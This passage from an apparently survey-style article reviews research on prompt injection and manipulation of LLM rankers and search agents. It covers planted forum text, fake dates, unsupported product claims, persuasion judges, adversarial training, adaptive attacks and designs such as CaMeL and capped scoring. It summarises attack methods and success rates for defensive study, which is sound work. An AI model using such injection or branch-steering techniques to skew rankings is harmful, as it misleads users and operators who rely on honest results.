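According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented business or product, counting only runs in which the agent received the text (last column). Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the business or product, and 34% to 61% cited the page.

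Longer pages gave only modest protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, they still named the business or product in 30% to 53% of the runs where they received the planted text. The topic mattered more than page length. With the short excerpts, STORM named an invented roadside assistance company every time it received the text but never named an invented cryptocurrency.

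Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM, it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The reports' average grade, assigned by a model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the variety of sources also fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is very small. The grades may understate it, since they note that the grades mostly reflect how well the agent writes and may miss the value of first-hand experience. The block also can't cover every site where strangers can post.

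In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that language models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website. A source weight would fix that, but these systems would still depend on the judgement of Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors, a problem Triedman describes in the same article. If an operator gives Reddit a high weight because its discussions are often useful, every post there gets that weight, including one from someone who joined today to advertise a restaurant.

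A safer rule would give each page the weight of the least trusted person who can write on it. This would push most forum threads to the bottom, including those with good advice. The operator could instead weight each comment by the history of the account that posted it, but would then need a reputation score that resists fake accounts.

### Dates that the model reads

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether rerankers respond to a date at the start of a passage. Seven models, none newer than 2024, reranked the top 100 BM25 passages for each of 129 web queries. The researchers then added invented dates to the resulting list and had the models rerank it. The dates rose by one year per place, from 1926 for the first passage to 2025 for the last.

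The average date of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. A single passage that moved from 58th place into the top ten and pushed out the tenth would move the average forward by 4.8 years. The largest move by any passage was 95 places.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Because the newest dates start at the bottom, any reshuffling brings newer dates into the top ten and older ones into the bottom ten, even if the model ignores the dates. The paper doesn't report a second reranking of the undated list, which would have measured how much the order changes without dates.

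Fang and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. Four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had graded as equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and had the models choose again. Llama-3-8B reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, Llama-3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Some close choices might flip after any edit, so these rates may overstate the effect of the date. Repeating the test with the same date on both passages would show how often that happens.

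An attacker who can add a date to a listing can therefore probably raise its rank somewhat when a language model does the ranking. The added date has no effect on a scoring formula that takes the time of receipt from the server's log.

This protection disappears if the operator also gives the text to a model, because the model will see the stated date whatever the log contains. Removing date lines first helps only partly, because the rest of the text can also claim to be new. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes published attacks that present a false answer as an update confirmed by the latest data, or that add timestamps to it. Dates on honest pages can also mislead. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits, such as a corrected typo, which still reset the "last updated" date.

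A formula can favour new items more strongly than a model does. Qwen2.5-72B kept its choice in 91% of pairs even though the chosen passage appeared to be 45 years older. Under AuthRank's decay, a passage that old would normally have lost its entire link score decades ago. But an operator can read and change the decay rule, whereas finding out how much weight a model gives to a date requires tests like Fang's.

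### Checking claims against records

Source and date describe an item as a whole, so they can't separate a trusted shop's true claims from its false ones. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that if two sellers publish the same description and it is true of only one product, no ranker can tell which one without evidence from outside the listing.

The researchers built a test from 50 product searches with five listings each. For each search, they wrote several versions of one listing. One version added claims that the supplied outside records supported, and another added similar claims that none of those records supported. The unsupported claims may still be true.

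Unsupported claims raised the listing's rank with Qwen2.5-7B, but only by about a quarter to a third of a place on average. With two other models, they gave no statistically significant advantage over the plain listing. Invented detail therefore doesn't always produce large gains, although the researchers, unlike the attackers in earlier sections, didn't revise the text to suit the ranker.

Their countermeasure extracts the claims that matter to the query and compares them with records such as buyer reviews and certification registries. In this experiment the adjusted score was

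$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} - 40 \times \text{share of relevant claims without support}$$

where relevance is a language model's rating from 0 to 100. If a listing has a rating of 80 and one of its four relevant claims lacks support, its score falls to 70.

With the correct labels supplied, the penalty reduced the share of unsupported listings that reached the top three from 65% to 43%, while the share of honest detailed listings that did so stayed at 75%. When Xia and colleagues added records that confirmed the unsupported claims, without changing the listings, the rate for the unsupported listings returned to 65%.

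A real system would have to produce the labels itself. The researchers tested three language models as judges, and none met the reliability standard set in advance. The best one caught 82% of the unsupported claims and wrongly penalised 4% of the others. Its labels still gave unsupported listings 79% of the reduction that the correct labels gave, so an imperfect judge may be useful for ranking even if its individual verdicts aren't reliable enough to show to a seller.

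Missing records are a harder problem, because even a perfect judge can't find support that nobody has collected. When the researchers removed the records behind the honest listings' extra claims, the share of these listings that ranked in the top three fell from 75% to 45%, almost as low as the share for unsupported listings. A small seller with few reviews would face this penalty, much as a new author does under AuthRank.

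The operator also has to collect the records from someone other than the seller. Xia and colleagues cite Truly Organic, which altered another company's organic certificate to pass it off as its own and paid $1.7 million to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission. Looking the company up in the certifier's registry would be much safer than accepting a copy of the certificate.

### Combining source weights with a vote

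A system can also compare what its sources claim and discard those that disagree with the majority. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this for search results. A language model first answers the question separately from each document, so text planted in one can't affect the answer drawn from another. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The language model writes the final answer from this set.

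Suppose documents 1, 2 and 4 name one car as the country's best seller, and documents 3 and 5, both planted, name another. The largest set without a contradiction is 1, 2 and 4, so the planted documents are excluded.

The method is certain to remove exactly the planted documents if the comparison never makes a mistake, the honest documents all agree, and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents. Shen and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an imperfect comparison. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the comparison's errors are independent and sufficiently rare, the chance that a planted document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

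The permitted error rates depend on constants in the theorem. With 20 documents, four of them planted, one choice of constants allows the comparison model to find a false contradiction between honest documents about 1.6% of the time and to miss a contradiction involving a planted document about 25% of the time. The 1.6% limit is hard to meet. The model used for the comparisons makes errors about 9% of the time on a standard benchmark and 30% on a deliberately difficult one, although those benchmarks also count other kinds of error. The theorem may be stricter than necessary. In simulations with 5% false contradictions and up to 40% missed ones, planted documents rarely got through until the attacker controlled more than about 3 of 10 documents or 7 of 20.

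A second version, for longer lists, uses source weights. It repeatedly draws a small group of documents, choosing those with higher weights more often, and gets one answer from each group. It then takes a vote among these answers. If planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, a group of two contains none of them with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that in 20 draws, the probability that at least half of the groups are clean is at least 97.86%.

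That figure is guaranteed for the final answer only if the vote always succeeds when half the groups are clean, which assumes a nearly perfect comparison. Under the one-fifth limit for an imperfect comparison, at least 80% of groups must be clean. The expected 81% barely exceeds this, so the same bound would require about 19,000 draws instead of 20.

The weights determine which documents an attacker has to control. The experiments used a list of 50 documents, each with 90% of the weight of the one above it. The top four documents therefore hold 35% of the total weight, and the bottom 25 hold less than 7%. With groups of two, the guarantee no longer holds once planted documents have about 29% of the weight, even with a perfect comparison. An attacker could fill the bottom half of the list without reaching that limit, but would exceed it by taking the top four places.

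The tests fit this pattern. With Mistral-7B and one set of questions, the weighted version answered 72% correctly without an attack. Accuracy stayed at 72% with a planted command in 50th place but fell to 54% with the command in first place. Ordinary generation from the same 50 documents did worse, with 9% correct when the command was in 50th place and 41% when it was in first.

These ranks didn't measure how trustworthy the sources were, however. Google's excerpts often left out important information, so the researchers reordered them with a neural reranker that reads the text. They then placed the attack at chosen ranks, so the experiments measure the effect of an attack at a given rank, not how hard it is to reach that rank. A source weight assigned by the operator would fit the method's assumptions better, because injected text can influence a reranker.

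Voting also works better for questions with one correct answer than for recommendations. Two honest reviewers can prefer different headphones, and a planted review can praise the same models as everyone else and add one more model. Finally, a majority means little if one person wrote several of the documents, as in Chen and colleagues' false-consensus attack. The operator could allow one vote per owner instead of one per page, but would have to find out who owns each page.

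## Trials of defences that leave the ordering to the model

Source weights and votes add information from outside an item's text. An operator can instead keep the language model as the ranker and try to make it more resistant to injected content. Researchers have tried screening items before the model ranks them, training models on attacks, and telling the model which text is untrusted.

### A judge that looks for persuasion

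*SCI-Defense* uses a second language model to score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning towards a purchase. The model's instructions give an ordinary and a manipulative example of each device. For instance, a single plain certification should score low, while many endorsements together should score high.

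In practice, the highest-scoring device determines whether a listing is flagged. If its score *m* is at least 0.65, the listing's total is at least 0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65), and the system flags any total of 0.55 or more. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so one device is enough to flag a listing at 0.8 (a total of at least 0.59) but not at 0.7 (0.53). The operator can therefore tell a seller which device caused the flag. Of two narrower checks, one looks for strings to which a small language model assigns very low probability, and the other looks for listings stuffed with query words, specifications and uses. The ranker orders all the listings as usual, and ordinary code then moves the flagged ones to the bottom.

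The researchers tested the defence on 1,152 texts generated with CORE, the attack that revises its text in response to the ranking. The defence caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 clean texts. The share of attacked items that ended in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. On web passages, the defence caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the fake reviews, because arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch.

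The judge flagged only 1.7% of honest listings that a model had rewritten in a more fluent or simpler style. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked about as many CORE attacks as the judge did, but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest sellers' items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the judge. Even so, at a 1.2% error rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 12,000 listings in a catalogue of a million honest ones. It also doesn't check whether claims are true, so a seller who accurately describes a rival's faults could score as high as one who invents them. It needs one extra model call for every candidate.

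The judge mostly misses text that promotes an item without arguing for it. It flagged only 2% to 3% of rewrites that added a confident tone or statistics. An attack that listed every conceivable use for the product improved its rank in 17.5% of queries, but the defence caught this attack only 0.8% of the time. CORE attacks reached the top three in 51% of tests at full length, and in 17.5% to 19% when cut to the length of an honest listing. With the defence in place, the shortened attacks still reached the top three in 15% to 19% of tests.

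The judge may also be open to injection, since it is a language model that reads the seller's text. The published prompt places that text after the judge's instructions. The software counts any missing score as zero, so a listing that led the judge to give an unusable answer would pass this check. The prompt also includes the names of competing products, so a seller could try to influence the verdict on a rival through a product name. The researchers did not test these weaknesses and left a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

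Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, tested a different judge, which answers a single question about whether a description is meant to influence a ranking system. They set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions. It then caught about three-quarters of the rewrites that added quotations or statistics, but only 31% of general "content improvement" rewrites and 10% of those in an authoritative tone. It caught 60% of the texts that the TAP attack produced with a Llama model, and 22% when a Qwen model wrote them. A threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on four datasets flagged 43% of the original descriptions in a fifth, which had only 30 products. An operator would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each catalogue. (The benchmark also helps explain the conflicting results for StealthRank: the same texts gained about five times as much rank under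 that method's own evaluation script as under a shared one.)

### Training a ranker on attacks

A pointwise ranker gives each passage a score, so the aim of training is easy to state: an attack should not raise the score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{original}})^2$$

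If an inserted sentence raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the score falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. When the inserted text is the query itself, the penalty instead applies if an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one.

In one trial, researchers trained versions of a small reranker against different attacks and tested each version on several. The table shows attack success rates in percent. For the unrelated-sentence attack, success means any rise in a relevant passage's score. For the other two, it means an irrelevant passage reached first place.

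| Trained against | Unrelated sentence inserted | Query inserted | Tokens swapped | Average nDCG@10, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1 | 3.08 | 97.9 | 0.615 |
| Character and word edits | 23.0 | 3.05 | 95.2 | 0.621 |
| Token swaps | 21.8 | 2.96 | 88.3 | 0.615 |
| Inserted text | 0.2 | 0.03 | 100 | 0.619 |
| A combination | 0.3 | 0.03 | 94.5 | 0.624 |

Training against inserted text nearly eliminated successful attacks of that kind without making the ranking worse, but it didn't help against token swaps. Training against edits or swaps didn't help against inserted text. Combining these kinds of training protected better against both attacks. It raised the average number of steps that token swaps needed from 62 to 151, although they still usually succeeded when allowed up to 512 steps.

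The inserted sentences were random ones from Wikipedia and web passages. The reranker learned to give no credit for irrelevant text, but a fake review of the product is relevant to the query, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would help against persuasion.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a reranker directly on persuasive text, using only 36 examples. They trained it to rank both the original page and another relevant page above a copy rewritten by generative engine optimisation tools. With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the use of honest sources rose slightly. A second stage gives the answering model written advice drawn from earlier successes and failures. With both stages, the share of answers using the rewritten page, averaged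 over five answering models, fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. Four of the seven rewriting tools tested contributed no training examples.

This is the most encouraging result on ranking itself, but a rate close to zero may mean that the reranker ranks good pages lower for their style. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, and some of those originals would have deserved a citation. An honest author who uses the same tools would presumably lose rank too. Li and colleagues also prepared the attack texts in advance and did not revise them against the trained reranker.

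### Separating instructions from data

Other defences target planted commands in any task, including ranking. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) sends the developer's instructions and the outside text to the model in two parts, separated by reserved tokens. A filter deletes those tokens from the outside text, so an attacker can't fake the boundary exactly. *StruQ* also trains the model on examples where the outside text contains extra commands that it has to ignore. The defence cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%, but the two optimised attacks tested still succeeded 9% and 58% of the time on a Llama model.

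SecAlign keeps the separation but changes the training. The model sees an input with a planted command, an answer to the developer's request and an answer to the attacker's, and learns to prefer the answer to the developer. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that this reduced the success of optimised attacks to about zero as well. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods on more varied tasks and found them less effective than their developers had reported.

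*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the test closest to ranking, in which a model chooses one software tool from a retrieved list of descriptions. The attacker adds one tool with an optimised description. The model still chose that tool 93% to nearly 100% of the time with StruQ and 87% to 97% with SecAlign. The attacker's descriptions make the tool seem suited to the task and contain no obvious command, so training a model to ignore commands does not protect against them.

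The simplest defences change only the prompt. One puts markers around outside text, and another repeats the user's request after it. Li and colleagues tried a fixed warning about manipulated sources, which reduced the average attack success rate only from 50.3% to 47.0%. On GPT-5.5 the rate fell more, from 45.5% to 36.4%, but the use of honest sources also fell, from 90% to 72% of its level in clean searches. The warning apparently made that model less likely to rely on sources in general.

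### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated searches that learned from each failure. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Markers and repeated requests had held the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them over 95% of the time. StruQ failed in every case they tried, and the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

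On a selected set of tasks, contestants in an online competition collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. These results make it hard to rely on any defence tested only against fixed attacks, including Yin and colleagues' fine-tuned detector and the Flan-T5 rankers that resisted two known commands.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies in size. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average against one small model, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries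 and 66% at the full budget.

Several of StruQ's developers have since replied with a stronger method. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify two faults in Meta-SecAlign. It trained on weak, fixed attacks, and its training objective kept the model close to the original, undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs. Both objectives depend on a margin:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{right answer})}{\pi(\text{attacker's answer})} - \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{right answer})}{\pi_0(\text{attacker's answer})}\right]$$

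π is the probability that the model in training gives a particular answer to the attacked input, π₀ is the original model's probability of giving the same answer, and *β* is 0.1. The larger the margin, the less training changes the model. Meta-SecAlign computes π₀ on the attacked input, and SecPO computes it on the same input without the attack.

Suppose the original model favours the attacker's answer 100 to 1 when attacked and the right answer 100 to 1 when not attacked. A partly trained model that is now evenly split under attack has a margin of +0.46 under the old objective, which counts as good progress. Under SecPO the margin is −0.46, and the training gradient is about 1.6 times as large.

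SecPO also searches for a strong attack on each training example, with up to 240 attempts. On tasks for AI agents, with up to 800 attempts per task, the success rate of adaptive attacks was 8.8% with SecPO, down from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign. Average performance on ordinary tasks did not fall. Training the first, smaller model took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, but other developers can reuse the resulting attacks. The lower success rate weakens the view that adaptive attackers always win, but the tests did not include ranking, and another group may yet find a stronger attack.

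*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links some trained defences to shortcuts that cause false refusals and worse reasoning on harmless input. A ranker with such a shortcut might mark down a recipe or a repair manual because it is full of instructions.

### Claims that no command filter covers

SecPO does resist some commands that are close to the user's task. In 481 such cases, for example when planted text asked for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims as well as commands, using 90 cases in which the attacker could reach the same harmful result in different ways. In a refund dispute, for example, a buyer could demand a larger sum or falsely state that the platform had authorised it. A defence that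 detects and removes injections cut the success rate of direct demands to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

They count a false claim as an injection only if its source has no authority over the matter. A buyer's false claim about the platform's refund policy can count, because the buyer can't set that policy. But a seller is normally the authority on its own product, so a seller's lie about battery life is misinformation. Even a perfect defence against injection would leave a ranker exposed to that lie, and checking it usually takes independent evidence.

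Checks in ordinary code are more reliable where they can be used. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while code that searched the answers for the known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. A similar search can't detect a wrong ranking, because a list with the phone case on top is as well formed as the right one.

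### The case for keeping the model

These defences preserve the model's judgement of relevance. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the best model was far better at ranking than BM25 when there was no attack. An operator who replaces the model with a formula gives up that kind of gain on every query, including the many that no one tries to manipulate. A defended model could also put the unknown blog's true scoop first, which a score based only on source and date can't do.

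A defence that fails after hundreds of attempts may still be useful in a shop. A seller who tests each edit on the live ranking has to wait for the system to process it, and the shop can limit or investigate frequent changes. This protection is weaker if the seller can practise on a similar model elsewhere. An intruder trying to bury a security alert gets less feedback because they usually can't see the queue, but they may need to succeed only once.

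## Designs that take the ordering away from the model, and their tests

The defences in the previous section are meant to protect the model's judgement. An operator can instead assume that injected content will sometimes corrupt that judgement, and limit how far the model can then move an item in the ranking. Five designs do this, ranging from the strictest, in which the model has no influence on the order, to the loosest, in which software that reads the text decides only which items to leave out.

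Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind most of these designs: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build AI agents on this principle and apply them to ten cases, including a product recommender and a résumé screener, but run no tests. For most agents, a harmful action is something like sending an email or deleting a file, but for a ranker it is producing a manipulated order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a malicious résumé can still raise its own rank, since an applicant could do the same by sending a better-looking résumé. An operator who cares about the ranking has more reason to worry about this, because most attackers want to raise an item's rank.

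### A formula sets the order, and the model only summarises

The server records where each item came from and when it arrived. Code computes a score from those records and sorts the items. The model reads the top items and writes a summary only after the sorting is done.

Injected text can't change this order because the formula doesn't use it, but it can change what the reader learns. If a model summarizes ten security alerts in one paragraph, text injected into the ninth could lead it to describe the first as routine maintenance. An analyst who acts on the summary without looking at the list is still relying on the model to rank the alerts.

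In one résumé-screening design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, a similarity search picks the résumés closest to the job requirements without a language model reading them. If a model then summarises the best candidates, any of their résumés can inject text into the summary. To prevent this, the researchers have a model that sees only the job advertisement and the recruiter's request write a sentence with blanks, for example for how many more years of experience one candidate has than the others. Separate models read one résumé each to supply the numbers, and code does the subtraction. A résumé can't add a sentence to the summary, but it can still lead the model that reads it to report too many years.

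A simpler remedy is to summarise each item in a separate call and have code print the summaries in the formula's order. An item can then distort only its own summary. The reader loses any comparison between items, such as a note that four alerts belong to the same incident.

This design sacrifices more than the other four, because even an honest author's text cannot raise an item's rank. It suits queues where the records already contain most of the information that determines priority.

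### The model fills in fields, and code computes the score

Code can use some of what the model reads from a text if the model may return only values from a fixed set. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. It passes on only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer wrote. A privileged model acts on these values without seeing the text. The values can't carry a command from the text to the privileged model, however well the attacker words it.

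They built three agents with and without this separation.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The separation barely reduced success at shopping and scheduling. It reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by a third, because a bug report contains details that don't fit into fields such as a file number, a line number and a bug category.

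The shopping agent is the closest to a ranker. Its quarantined model reads each customer review separately and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The model that makes the purchase receives the median of each score. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If injected text turns one of the 9s into a 0, the median stays at 8, while the average would fall from 8.2 to 6.4. An attacker who writes three of the five reviews can set the median to any value.

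The shopping agent's 0% comes from a test of one fixed command in one review; Jacob and colleagues did not test groups of fake reviews. The design protects only against reviewers, because the purchasing model still reads the rest of the product page, including any text a seller injects into the description. The researchers also note that the method doesn't prevent deception, in which false text leads the quarantined model to return misleading values.

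A small pilot in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* also suggests that dropping free text helps. Qian and colleagues gave a model files in which websites describe themselves to AI systems. With manipulated files, the model adopted the attacker's target in 21 of 24 answers. When software passed on only the links from these files, the model did not clearly adopt the target in any answer, though one answer was uncertain.

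In ranking, however, an attacker may need only a wrong value. Suppose a company sorts its support inbox like this:

```
fields = model(message.text)       # urgency: low, normal or high
points = {low: 0, normal: 1, high: 3}
score  = source_weight[message.sender] + points[fields.urgency]
```

A known customer has a source weight of 1.0 and a stranger has 0.2. The customer's ordinary question scores 2.0. When a stranger writes that the company's payment system has failed, the model fills in the field as "high" and the message scores 3.2. The message contains no command, and the model filled in the field correctly given what the stranger wrote. The attacker has still chosen the value, even though the set of values is closed and the formula is deterministic.

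The same thing happens in hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that screening systems typically parse résumés into fields such as skills and experience, and often use fixed rules to match these against the job requirements. An applicant can change those fields directly by hiding a false qualification in the résumé. This may work on any system design, whereas a hidden command works only if a model reads and follows it.

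The company can limit the harm in three ways:

```
fields = model(message.text)
points = {low: 0, normal: 0.1, high: 0.5}    # cap: text adds at most 0.5
if fields.urgency == high and not monitoring.shows_fault():
    fields.urgency = normal                  # cross-check against records
    send_to_human(message)                   # human review
score  = source_weight[message.sender] + points[fields.urgency]
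```

The cap alone reduces the stranger's score to 0.7, below the customer's 1.1. The cross-check reduces it to 0.3. Human review covers the case where the stranger is right and the monitoring has missed the fault. But an attacker could flood the reviewers with urgent claims, so the company needs to limit how many messages each sender, and all strangers together, can add to the review queue. The server also has to verify the sender, because an attacker could otherwise change the source weight by forging an address.

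Security alerts need the opposite precaution, because an intruder wants a low severity rating. The operator can let a field taken from the text raise an alert's priority but never lower it. *StateFence* (2026) measures this risk in a system where the model must choose a severity from a fixed list, by counting the alerts that the model rates correctly when clean but incorrectly when poisoned. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) inject text into one log field that an attacker could write to, and count how often the model labels a malicious log entry benign.

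### Tracking where each value came from

The split between a privileged and a quarantined model comes from Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" proposal. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on it. The privileged model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. For a shopping request, the program might fetch ten listings, have a quarantined model extract the price and battery life from each, and sort the listings. CaMeL then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before each action. A listing can't add a step because the program was finished before any model read the listing.

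*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in task performance when they tested it on systems in which several agents work together. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

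The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions for another, which then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by passing such text through a separate data channel. A ranking system can have the same flaw if one model summarizes each item in free text and a second model ranks the summaries, since an injected command can survive in a summary.

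*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches a label to every piece of data. In the simplest version, the label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from both is untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and a value computed from several others gets their combined list. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model and blocks an action if its labels break a rule. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable rules, but attacks still succeeded without them. With the rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

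These labels are also useful for ranking. In the headphones example, the operator is the only writer of a source weight. A pointwise score for listing A has two possible writers, the operator and A's seller. A listwise ranking has the sellers of A, B, C and D as writers, because the model read all four texts before placing A. In code, an operator could enforce a rule that any value with a seller among its writers may enter the score only through a capped term. This would keep a "topic" field that a model filled in from the text, or a source name taken from a byline, from entering the formula as a trusted record.

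Other parts of these systems protect a ranking much less. Costa and colleagues let a rule accept a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text because the answer can carry only one bit of information. That is too little to encode a new command for an agent, but enough to mark a message as urgent, which may decide whether it ranks first.

Fixing the program in advance doesn't protect the order either. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. Control-flow integrity means that an agent takes only actions from the approved plan, and data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can't steer the plan to an outcome the user didn't authorise. In branch steering, the attacker supplies false data so that the program takes a branch already in the plan. Sorting consists almost entirely of such branches, because the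 program puts A first if A's score is higher and D first if D's is. False data can therefore put the phone case on top even when the program runs exactly as planned, so an item's field values remain untrusted even when the program is safe.

Having a second model check the values may not help. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels produced a false reading that also passed a second model's check. Checking a value against a record that the item's author can't edit is safer.

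### The model scores each item alone, within a cap

This design uses pointwise ranking, but code limits the model's number to a fixed range and adds it to a deterministic score. As shown earlier, this prevents injected text from lifting an item past one that leads it by more than the cap. The model gives an overall judgement, so the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which properties matter, as they would with fixed fields. However, the operator can't see the reasons behind the number, and the model can't compare two close candidates directly.

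Each call has to start without memory of earlier items and without the names of competing products, because sellers can write those names. The product recommender designed by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues isolates customer reviews in the same way.

The cap limits the model less when the formula's scores are close together. If a hundred products have almost the same source weight and age, the model can determine their entire order even with a cap of 0.1. An operator can check this before launch on past lists by counting how many places each item would rise if it received the full 0.1 and the others received nothing.

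### The model orders items within bands

Another option is to sort items into bands with a formula and have the model order the items within each band, for instance by comparing them all in one call. This restores direct comparison. An item's text can move it to the top of its band and rearrange the others there, but can't move it into a higher band. In a band of five, an item can rise at most four places.

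In the earlier news example, the agency report scores 0.707, the trade site's article 0.566 and the unknown blog post 0.194. With a band boundary at 0.5, the text of the trade site's article could now move it to first place, which the cap of 0.1 prevented. The blog post stays last. The rule is easy to explain, but the boundary is arbitrary because an item at 0.51 always beats one at 0.49, even if the second is much better.

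Another problem is that decay moves articles into lower bands at different times. With a half-life of 24 hours, the trade site's article falls below 0.5 after about 4.3 hours and the agency report after 12. Between those times, the model can't rank the trade site's article above the agency report, even if it is clearly better. Bands based only on source weight avoid this problem, as do bands of fixed size, such as the top five and the next five. Banded ranking appears to have no published test against injected content, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the design.

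### A gate removes suspect items

The loosest design removes items that look manipulated from an existing ranking before a model reads them, and keeps the rest in order. Zhou and colleagues tested such a filter in *SearchInject* (November 2026). A small statistical model computes a risk score from an item's relevance to the query, signs of search manipulation such as repeated words or copied text, and the likelihood that the text contains an instruction. The software goes down a list of 100 candidates, skipping those that score above a threshold, until it has ten.

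For each of 300 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts, the researchers made four pages with planted instructions. One repeated words from the query in its title, one opened with a summary written for the query, one copied a relevant abstract, and one put query words in hidden metadata.

| Retriever | Crafted pages in the top ten, no gate | With the gate | nDCG@10 on clean data, no gate | With the gate |
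|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.6602 | 0.6584 |
| Latent semantic analysis, which groups related words | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.3000 | 0.2987 |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.4606 | 0.4593 |

With BM25, the gate lowered nDCG@10 by only 0.0018. Using both kinds of signal seems to matter. A gate that looked only for instructions let through 42% of crafted pages on average, and one that looked only for search manipulation lowered nDCG@10 by 0.11. This comparison is rough because the versions weren't matched for false-alarm rate.

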